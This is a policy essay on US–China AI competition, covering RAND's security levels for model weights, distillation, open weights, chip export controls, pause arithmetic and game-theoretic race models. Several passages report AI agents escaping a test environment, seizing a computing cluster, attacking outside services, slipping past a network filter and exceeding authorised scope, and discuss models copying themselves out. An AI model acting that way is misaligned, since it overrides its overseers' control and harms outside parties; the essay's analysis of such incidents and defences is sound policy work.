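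Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The team sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind a single operation. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, most of which somebody had already used against real systems. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. The team used these scores and further rounds of expert comment to decide which protections a developer would need against each class. Each of the resulting security levels (SL1 to SL5) includes all the protections of the levels below it.

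| Level | What the system should withstand | Who might attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who pick no particular target |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
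| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, in the handful of operations that matter most to them |

A system at one of the first four security levels can "likely" thwart its class of attacker. The wording is more cautious for the highest level, SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations it faces.

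In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. They also believed that off-the-shelf products could not yet protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. They did not grade individual companies, but many of their experts thought that developers already had many of the measures in place, mostly those at the lower levels. A careful company could therefore expect to stop amateurs and opportunists and, with much more effort, criminals and disloyal employees, but it had no reliable defence against a foreign state that made the theft a top priority.

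These findings rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about state attackers, who matter most in a competition with China. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. They also disagreed about the burden of the stricter measures. Several insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall as low as a few dozen, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

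Keeping a frontier model from Chinese intelligence takes at least SL4 and probably SL5. Stopping at SL3, which might seem enough against terrorists, would be a mistake even for someone indifferent to the US–China rivalry. A state that stole a model might guard it badly or pass it on, and terrorists who could never have broken into the American laboratory might then get it.

### What developers and governments have done since

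Some developers have adopted RAND's levels or similar ones. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses them to set how tightly the company should guard models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a security standard designed to stop most non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated states. Governments have asked for less. California requires developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to plan for threats from insiders and non-state outsiders. Neither requires a company to withstand a top-priority operation by a state.

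Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since called for a national effort to reach the top level, citing both state hackers and weaker adversaries who will increasingly have AI models to help them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, chip suppliers and national security officials, are working out how to get there. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for AI data centres, but companies still have to build data centres that meet it.

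Outside estimates put actual security well below that. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, but the group got in on the day Anthropic launched a programme that limited who could use the model.

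Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told an interviewer he was 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the claim but cites no evidence for it. The article does point out that if spies are inside the laboratories, faster development only gives them more to steal, which weakens the case that speed alone protects the American lead.

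Good security also helps protect against the AI itself, a danger the 2024 study left out. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their own agents hacked into outside systems. A hardware limit on how much data can leave a secure network, one of the SL4 measures, would hinder a model trying to copy itself elsewhere as much as it would hinder a spy. So the same spending can help the US compete with China and address fears of misuse and loss of control, which very few measures in this debate can do.

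A company that reached SL5 could still lose part of its lead through distillation, in which another developer trains its own model on the answers the company sells to customers. Few thefts of weights are publicly known, according to Alper, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said that companies based in China were distilling leading American models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. China rejects such claims and has promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation usually produces a weaker imitation, so it shortens a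 lead without ending it.

Washington has meanwhile applied export law to models themselves. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a one-line summary in Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). If this is right, officials used a tool associated with the US–China rivalry to get an American company to add safeguards.

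### Models that need no thief

Nevo and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their study, because securing particular copies of a public model has no value. On future models, they write only that the decision to publish weights should depend partly on whether the risks justify controlling access. They do not mention China in this recommendation, and their position is more permissive than that of Matheny, who had wanted a power to block publication.

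In a RAND follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the 2024 method to research ideas, meaning techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. They, too, take no side on whether the world is better off if such ideas spread or if someone controls them, calling the question "highly contested". But they warn that cheap techniques for improving a finished model could let small teams, or even individuals, get much more out of the models that anyone can download.

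People who want the United States to win the competition with China have a strong reason to favour publishing model weights. On 20 November 2026, in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), two committee chairmen announced the results of a joint investigation. In their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also published, they found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. They attributed this partly to the lack of an American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. The chairmen compared the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the two companies' network equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid to remove it. The chairmen's recommendations begin with a section called "Build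 the American Alternative."

The same report criticizes Chinese developers for extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, and it wants them to face consequences. But a company that publishes its weights gives Chinese developers far more than distillation could, and makes those weights available to terrorists too. The White House's AI Action Plan contains the same conflict, because it promotes open weights while asking federal agencies to help developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders.

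Nvidia defended open release in a letter that Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI backed. According to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*, the letter makes both claims in the headline and warns against "premature restrictions." The safety claim has some merit, because researchers who hold a model's weights can examine it without the company's permission, and a hospital can use the model to look for flaws in its own software without sending sensitive data to anyone.

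Supporters of open release also argue, more convincingly, that if people can already download an equally capable Chinese model, releasing an American one gives terrorists nothing new, while withholding it leaves everyone else dependent on the Chinese one. The European code of practice similarly exempts a model from its security duties if a more capable one is freely available.

This argument is convincing for models no better than the best public ones. It does not justify publishing a frontier model, because no comparable model is already public and the developer could not recall it if someone later discovered a dangerous ability. The argument also depends on knowing in advance what a model can do, and Nevo and colleagues described the assessment of large-scale risks as a "nascent field." If followed strictly, it would let the world's least cautious developer decide what everyone else may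 publish, because each release raises the level that others may match. Someone who fears catastrophe could accept an American open model that trails the best Chinese one, but that model might not win many customers.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A company can guard its weights by keeping a model on an isolated network and still publish its test results, let outsiders question it and tell the government what it plans to build. Nevo and colleagues wanted more outside involvement in security. From SL3 upwards, the measures they proposed include tests by an elite external team with access to the system's design and code. They also warned that one security team's peculiar view of the risks could affect people far beyond its own company.

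Protecting the ideas behind a model requires much more secrecy than protecting its weights. A good idea can leak in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it may be worth more than a stolen model, because a laboratory can use it in every model it trains afterwards. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A government that wanted to protect the whole American lead would therefore have to care about what researchers say and whom they meet.

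Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose levels of security for protecting ideas. At the fourth level, a company reviews its employees' publications, restricts their foreign travel and makes them report relationships. At the fifth, staff with security clearances work only at approved sites and may live there. The experts the researchers consulted mostly agreed that such measures would be costly but necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether protecting the ideas was worth the disruption.

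Outsiders would find it hard to judge a laboratory run in this way. Academics would see fewer papers, and an employee who thought a model was dangerous would have fewer people to tell. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from their second level upwards, which gives employees a way to raise concerns, but it helps only if whoever receives the warning can act on it.

The effect of strict secrecy on Beijing could be more serious. If Chinese officials can no longer learn from papers and conferences how far American laboratories have got, they will have to guess, and Mitre named mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress as a possible cause of war. A strategist who cares only about the lead might accept that risk, but someone who fears catastrophe has to weigh the greater danger of miscalculation against the reduced danger of theft.

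Every outside tester with deep access is another person a thief could exploit, and the group that reached Mythos Preview did so through a contractor. The US government could limit that risk by giving security clearances to a small number of inspectors and having them work inside the laboratory. It could hardly do the same for Chinese inspectors, who would work for one of the states that SL5 is meant to keep out. China would need some way to check what an American laboratory was doing without access to the weights.

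## The view that a US lead buys time for safety

Guarding weights and restricting chips both protect the US lead, the time by which the best American models precede equally capable Chinese ones. Someone who fears catastrophe may want that lead for reasons unrelated to national power, because a long one would let American developers stop at a dangerous point, work out what has gone wrong and fix it before anyone overtakes them. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, a developer that stops for half a year may be overtaken by one that takes fewer precautions. On this view, the United States should compete hard now so that it has time to be careful later.

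The argument holds only if four things are true. Chip controls must lengthen the US lead. Someone must be able to measure that lead, because a developer that doesn't know how far ahead it is can't know how long it can pause. American developers must use the lead to work on safety rather than to get further ahead. Finally, the outcome must be better with Americans in front.

### How RAND authors and others make the case

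In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), Lennart Heim, who then led RAND's research on compute, asked how the United States and its main partners could keep their leadership in AI while managing the security risks and letting useful technology spread. The paper examined the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The system sorted countries into three tiers: close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Heim explained that the framework used compute to influence where AI spread. If most large computing clusters are in the United States and allied countries, those governments keep their lead and can set security conditions for the companies that run the clusters.

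The framework did not require anyone to slow down. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, described it as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage in deals with other countries, a list that does not include time for safety. The framework might have shortened the lead. It controlled the weights of advanced models trained on American chips unless the developer published them, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries in the middle tier a reason to publish. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), the Commerce Department announced within four months that it would rescind the framework, calling it burdensome for industry and bad for diplomatic relations.

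In February 2025, Ashley Lin and Heim argued for tighter controls in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson*, after DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model and technology shares plunged. They called American leadership in computing power "one of the best tools for countering Chinese AI ambitions" and gave no safety reason for wanting it.

In August 2026, RAND's Tobias Sytsma came closer to the safety argument in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, which models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a dangerous capability. As chips and algorithms improve, the capability becomes cheaper to reproduce and more actors find it worth acquiring. Policing them may eventually cost more than the authorities can sustain. Export controls and rules on cloud access delay this by making the capability more expensive to acquire, but Sytsma doubts that they can contain it permanently. He wants governments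 to use the delay to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models have spread.

During the delay Sytsma describes, the leading developer can continue without slowing down while others prepare for its current capabilities to become common, whereas a pause uses up the developer's lead.

The fullest statements of this view in 2026 came from outside RAND. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, assessed the letter's claims in a report with 23 recommendations, seven meant to extend the US lead. IFP argues that a larger lead would make it easier for the government and the companies to justify more risk management.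 The companies could move computing power from automated AI research to alignment and security work or to serving customers. IFP also expects a larger lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations about global risks.

In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had set a target of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. It warned that in a neck-and-neck race companies would release models faster and with fewer safety checks, and that governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells models that compete with Chinese ones and would gain from the measures it recommends against distillation. It had also defended the Diffusion Framework, telling the government that delaying the rule would give China a window to smuggle chips through third countries. None of this makes its argument wrong, but its figures need independent support.

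### Whether chip controls lengthen the lead

Estimates of Chinese compute vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Many use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power as a mixed stock of chips. The figures below come from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), IFP, the research organisation Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and CNAS (2026).

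| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | Computing power of the AI chips Huawei makes, as a share of Nvidia's, on generous assumptions about Huawei | CFR |
| 50 to 100 times | US advantage over China in producing computing power | IFP |
| About 10 times | US advantage in the AI compute each country can use | IFP |
| 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Chips physically smuggled into China through 2025 | Epoch AI |
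| About 2.8 million H100-equivalents | All the compute available to China, including chips it can reach remotely abroad | ChinaTalk |
| About 2.3 million H200s' worth | The most that the US rule of January 2026 would let companies export to China | CNAS |

IFP names four reasons why the advantage in making chips is so much larger than the advantage in using them. Washington has approved some chip sales to China, and it has not stopped smuggling. It does not enforce rules meant to keep foundries such as TSMC from making chips for Chinese front companies. And Chinese developers can legally rent the best American chips through cloud services. According to IFP, the White House has said the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. IFP considers Kimi K3 the best Chinese model.

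Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. One started from indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other started from the number of dealers inside China and the volumes they sell, and gave about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody detects, and Epoch AI allowed for detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent. Its central estimate would be about a third of China's compute, not counting chips rented abroad.

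The estimates for rented chips are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests about 670,000 if press reports are accurate, and cites a ChinaTalk estimate of about one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled and a million rented gives almost 2.9 million, close to ChinaTalk's total. If that is right, more than half of the compute available to Chinese developers was smuggled or rented.

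In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export law to rented chips, but the Senate had not passed it by May, according to Anthropic. A commentary that RAND published in August 2025 had favoured renting chips to China over selling them, because the cloud company keeps the hardware and the US government can bargain at every renewal, according to a summary by CNAS (2025). But a developer can train a model just as well on rented chips as on its own, and the leverage is useful only if the government is prepared to cut customers off.

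Licensed chip sales to China have so far fallen short of what US rules allow. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, Nvidia sold no H20s after the Commerce Department agreed in July 2025 to license them, because Chinese authorities told companies not to buy them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had also earned nothing from sales of the much more powerful H200 to China, the newsletter AI Central reports. *Where Are They Now*, published in the newsletter Eye on China, describes a January 2026 directive in which Beijing ordered agents to block H200 imports. Beijing was in effect enforcing part of the American embargo for its own reasons, and it could change its mind. CNAS calculates that the exports the new rule permits would supply roughly twice as much computing power as Chinese factories can produce in 2026.

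A larger advantage in chips does not lengthen a lead by a predictable number of months. Lin and Heim, like Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, assume that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about 27 months of progress to match what its rival can do today (3.3 halvings of eight months each). Yet IFP estimates that Chinese models lag by only about eight months. The lag is shorter partly because the tenfold ratio compares whole countries, while a Chinese laboratory can concentrate its chips on a single large training run. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the answers of American models, which saves them much of the experimentation.

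IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the US compute advantage from ten times to well over a hundred times, but it expects this to add only "several months" to the lead. It also cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months. If both figures are right, stopping distillation would extend the lead about as much as tighter controls would, though the distillation estimate comes from the industry that stands to gain.

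Some critics believe the controls will shorten the lead in the long run. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively. Lin and Heim had already answered a related claim, that scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive. They pointed out that American companies also work constantly to use less compute, and that if scarcity helped, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. DeepSeek had also acquired its cluster of 10,000 A100 chips before the controls began. It reported training its V3 model on H800s, which matched the restricted H100 and remained legal to export until October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore mainly reflects gaps in the early rules, and is weaker evidence of what well-designed rules could do.

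Their reply holds up well against the evidence so far. In his June testimony, Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. Huawei is improving, but more slowly than Nvidia. That supports a modest version of the claim about controls, which is that they have kept China short of compute and that the shortage probably adds some months to the lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic. It predicts that controls alone will largely fail to buy the United States time, and smuggling is only one of the reasons it gives.

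### Whether anyone can measure it

IFP bases its figure of eight months on historical trends, and so expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China that the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more." Anthropic also says at least several months, but acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. In April 2025, Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, though he argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the United States would keep a large advantage in total compute.

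Whether he was right depends on how the lead is measured. Stanford researchers estimated that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 per cent by March 2026, from more than 30 percentage points, according to Eye on China. A gap that small can still mean a lag of many months. If the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 88, the gap is two points, but if an American model first scored 88 eight months earlier, the lag is eight months. Scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so the gap in points can shrink while the lag in months stays the same.

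Public tests also cover only the models that developers let people test. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and it says Chinese laboratories now seem to be withholding their best models too. Each government is therefore comparing its own country's best models with whatever the other side has chosen to show. The lag also varies by ability, so a Chinese model might be level at writing code and a year behind at biology. A decision about whether to pause should consider the lag in the ability that made the pause necessary.

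People who reject the strategy agree that it depends on knowing the size of the lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls racing for a unilateral advantage "highly dangerous," but lists an accurate estimate of the lead among the things a government would need if it tried. That estimate would require clear visibility into other countries' models, chip production and overall progress. IFP wants better intelligence on foreign AI development for similar reasons. If a government estimated its lead at eight months, but could be wrong by four months in either direction, it could safely count on only four.

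### A six-month pause with a four-month lead

Suppose that the best Chinese model is four months behind and every American developer stops for six months to fix a safety problem. If Chinese laboratories continue at their usual pace, they catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the Americans resume. If chip controls had already added three months to the American lead, it would have started at seven months, and the Americans would resume one month ahead.

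The American lead after a pause is L + A − rP, where L is the present Chinese lag in months, A is the number of months that controls add, P is the length of the pause in months, and r is how many months of normal progress the Chinese laboratories make in each month of the pause. If r is 1, controls have to add at least two months for the Americans not to fall behind. If L is eight months, as IFP estimates, the Americans could stop for six months and resume two months ahead without new controls.

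The value of r is hard to predict. It could fall because Chinese developers who learn from American models would soon have nothing new to copy, and discovering a technique is usually slower than imitating it. If r fell to 0.5, the Americans would still be a month ahead after the pause, even without controls. But Beijing might spend heavily to exploit the pause, or Chinese laboratories might use their own AI systems to speed up research. If r were 1.5, the Americans would resume five months behind, or two months behind with the three months added by controls.

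The United States also has to gain the added months before the pause begins. Chips already in China keep working, and a government that announces its plans gives buyers time to stock up. Lin and Heim describe how reports of a US plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory appeared in July 2024, five months before the restriction took effect, and allowed China to stockpile it. If a government waited for a crisis before tightening its controls, it would gain very little from them during a six-month pause.

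### Whether American developers would spend it on safety

The example assumed that all American developers stop together. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work for safety reasons, but they acted separately. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment in July, taken over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

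OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

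These pauses show that companies will give up some speed for safety. But the companies were reacting to things that had already gone wrong, and the August pause was short. If IFP is right about the lag, OpenAI's two-week pause used about a sixteenth of the American lead over China. Perhaps two weeks was enough to fix the problem. OpenAI may also have been worried about much closer rivals than those in China.

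American companies release competing models within weeks of one another. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Customers who don't want to wait for OpenAI can switch to either company, and both can get chips without evading export controls. A paused developer could therefore lose its position to another American company long before a Chinese laboratory caught up.

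In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy follows the same logic as the argument for a US lead, because it makes caution depend on being ahead. But the competitor may be OpenAI, and chip controls on China do not increase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

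Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to deal with this in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could arrange alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also breach antitrust law, and the legal protection IFP recommends would cover only sharing information about threats.

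A government could impose the same pause on every company, but the White House has shown no interest in doing so. In late September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes," as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which does not commit the companies to slow down.

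His administration has nevertheless shown that it can halt the use of a model quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, ordering the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible way round the models' safeguards against cyber attacks, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser in Lawfare. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. This general shutdown was accidental, and the order did not limit the training of new models.

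Unlike those who want a longer lead, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate it better at home without stifling competition. But domestic rules would strengthen the argument for a lead. If every American developer had to stop at the same point, none would lose customers to another by stopping, and the lag of Chinese models would become the main limit on how long they could wait.

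IFP proposes setting thresholds for the automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks, and encouraging companies to move resources from that research into safety work or wider use of existing models. It also asks that any measure avoid systematically penalising more cautious companies. These recommendations are milder than a general stop. They are meant to prepare for a slowdown, and IFP leaves open when anyone should slow down. In Anthropic's scenario of a successful 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing," so American developers cannot be using much of their lead to pause.

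A lead can still help defenders when nobody slows down, and Sytsma recommends using it this way. Anthropic says that Firefox fixed more security bugs in the month after it gained access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. If comparable Chinese models are eight months away, other software makers have that long to do the same. IFP recommends a similar head start for biology, including rules requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. Screening controls something that an attacker needs besides a model. This version of the argument has better evidence than the version about pauses, and it requires less of AI companies, since they can keep competing while others use their models to prepare.

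### Whether being ahead leads to a better outcome

Anthropic's best evidence that it matters who leads is about safeguards. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results give people who fear misuse a good reason to prefer an American lead. They provide little evidence about loss of control, and the systems that attacked Hugging Face in July were American.

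Others have asked how much power an AI lead would bring. RAND's 2025 study of how AGI could affect the rise and fall of nations covered eight scenarios. More recently, Matan Chorev, who runs the division responsible for most of RAND's AI work, and his colleague Salman Ahmed set out the capabilities states need to turn AI into national power. In an interview with RAND, Chorev said the United States and China would find it harder than they hoped to turn an AI advantage into geopolitical dominance, because they would still depend on others for resources, inputs and markets. He said emerging powers would fall further behind both, since none has the combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy needed to develop frontier AI.

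CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, reaches a similar conclusion about the two leading countries. A state that built AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that would prove unworkable. CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between Washington and Beijing:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
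- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

The inclusion of loss of control matters here, because a country could reach AGI first and be weaker for it.

Being first at the frontier may also matter less than using AI widely. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and criticises American security circles for preparing for a sprint to AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that open models are letting Chinese factories generate industrial data with less compute, and that this data will improve China's AI. China might therefore be ahead in manufacturing even if controls preserved a long American lead in training.

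If countries gain power from AI slowly, through wide use, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters less than the competition framing implies. A country also gives up less by pausing, because it can recover most of what it loses during two months in second place. But if AGI could suddenly produce a decisive weapon of the kind Mitre described, being two months behind could be fatal. A government that believed this would have the strongest reason to build a lead and would be least willing to give up any of it for safety.

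The argument that a US lead buys time for safety is therefore strongest for someone who thinks being ahead matters but falling briefly behind would not be a disaster. CNAS seems to hold that view. It wants to keep American technology from helping China's AI development, but it also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if a country that comes second can still catch up.

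## The view that racing is itself the danger

Advocates of building a lead to gain time for safety work largely treat the pace of Chinese progress as fixed. But American efforts to get ahead could spur China to hurry, as Mitre warned a crash programme might. Both governments might then cut back on precautions to keep up with each other, which could cause the disaster that the advocates wanted time to avoid.

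Three RAND papers examine this possibility with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. RAND has worked on game theory since at least 1950, when two of its mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

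### When the risk outweighs the gain from being first

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out the simplest of the three models in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two identical countries choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive A. The other receives B, the benefit of using a technology its rival developed.

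If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. This cost covers misuse by non-experts, loss of control and conflict between great powers. A country can therefore expect these payoffs:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
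|---|---|---|
| **Country stays at baseline** | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

If its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, neither country gains by abandoning mutual restraint. But mutual racing is also stable, so the game is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do whatever the other does.

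Abraham and colleagues describe this as a comparison between the benefits of being first and the risks of haste. The formula is more favourable to restraint than that description suggests, because c has to exceed only the part of the benefit that comes from haste. Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second, and accelerating while the other holds back raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 90 per cent. Haste then adds 40 to its expected benefit, so a shared risk (c) that both countries value at 41 is enough to make restraint stable.

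The two framings affect opposite sides of this formula. Stressing how much power AGI will bring raises A − B, while stressing catastrophe raises c. An adviser who gives a government both warnings raises both, and may leave it as inclined to race as before.

Fear alone doesn't end a race between two countries once it has begun. When the rival is accelerating, a country gains by joining in however large c is, because it will suffer that harm anyway. This result depends on the assumption that one racer creates all the danger and a second adds none, which the paper lists among its limitations. The paper also assumes that both countries suffer c even if the careful one reaches AGI first, which excludes the argument that a careful leader protects everyone. If a careful winner avoided the harm, a country would have some reason to stay careful even against a racing rival.

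Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risk and a way for each side to check what the other is doing. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where adversaries recognised a common danger and restrained themselves.

They also let the game run for many rounds, with a chance in each that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country commits to one speed throughout, restraint is stable only when (1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] is less than the extra interim return a country earns by staying at baseline instead of accelerating alone. Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round.

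Suppose the term in square brackets is 20. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to yield about 2.2 more per round than haste. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to yield 20 more. This is hard to achieve in an industry where companies make money by releasing better models sooner. The threat of retaliation makes restraint somewhat easier to sustain. If each country would respond to a single acceleration by accelerating permanently, and AGI is unlikely enough in any one round, restraint can last as long as mutual restraint yields more than mutual acceleration.

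### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Two countries compete for a prize of 100. If both accelerate or neither does, each can expect half the prize, while a country that accelerates alone wins it 90 per cent of the time. Each country that accelerates adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which both countries lose D. In the table, D is 200 and the payoff of the country on the left comes first.

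| | Rival restrains itself | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains itself** | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| **Country accelerates** | 70, −10 | 10, 10 |

A country that accelerates alone expects 90 from the prize and loses 20 to the risk, which leaves 70. Its rival expects 10 from the prize and loses the same 20, which leaves −10. If both accelerate, each expects 50 from the prize and loses 40, because there are two sources of danger. Whatever its rival does, a country does better by 20 if it accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 10 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had held back.

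Accelerating always gains a country 40 of the prize and adds risk equal to one tenth of D. The gain and the added risk are equal when D is 400. Above that, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other.

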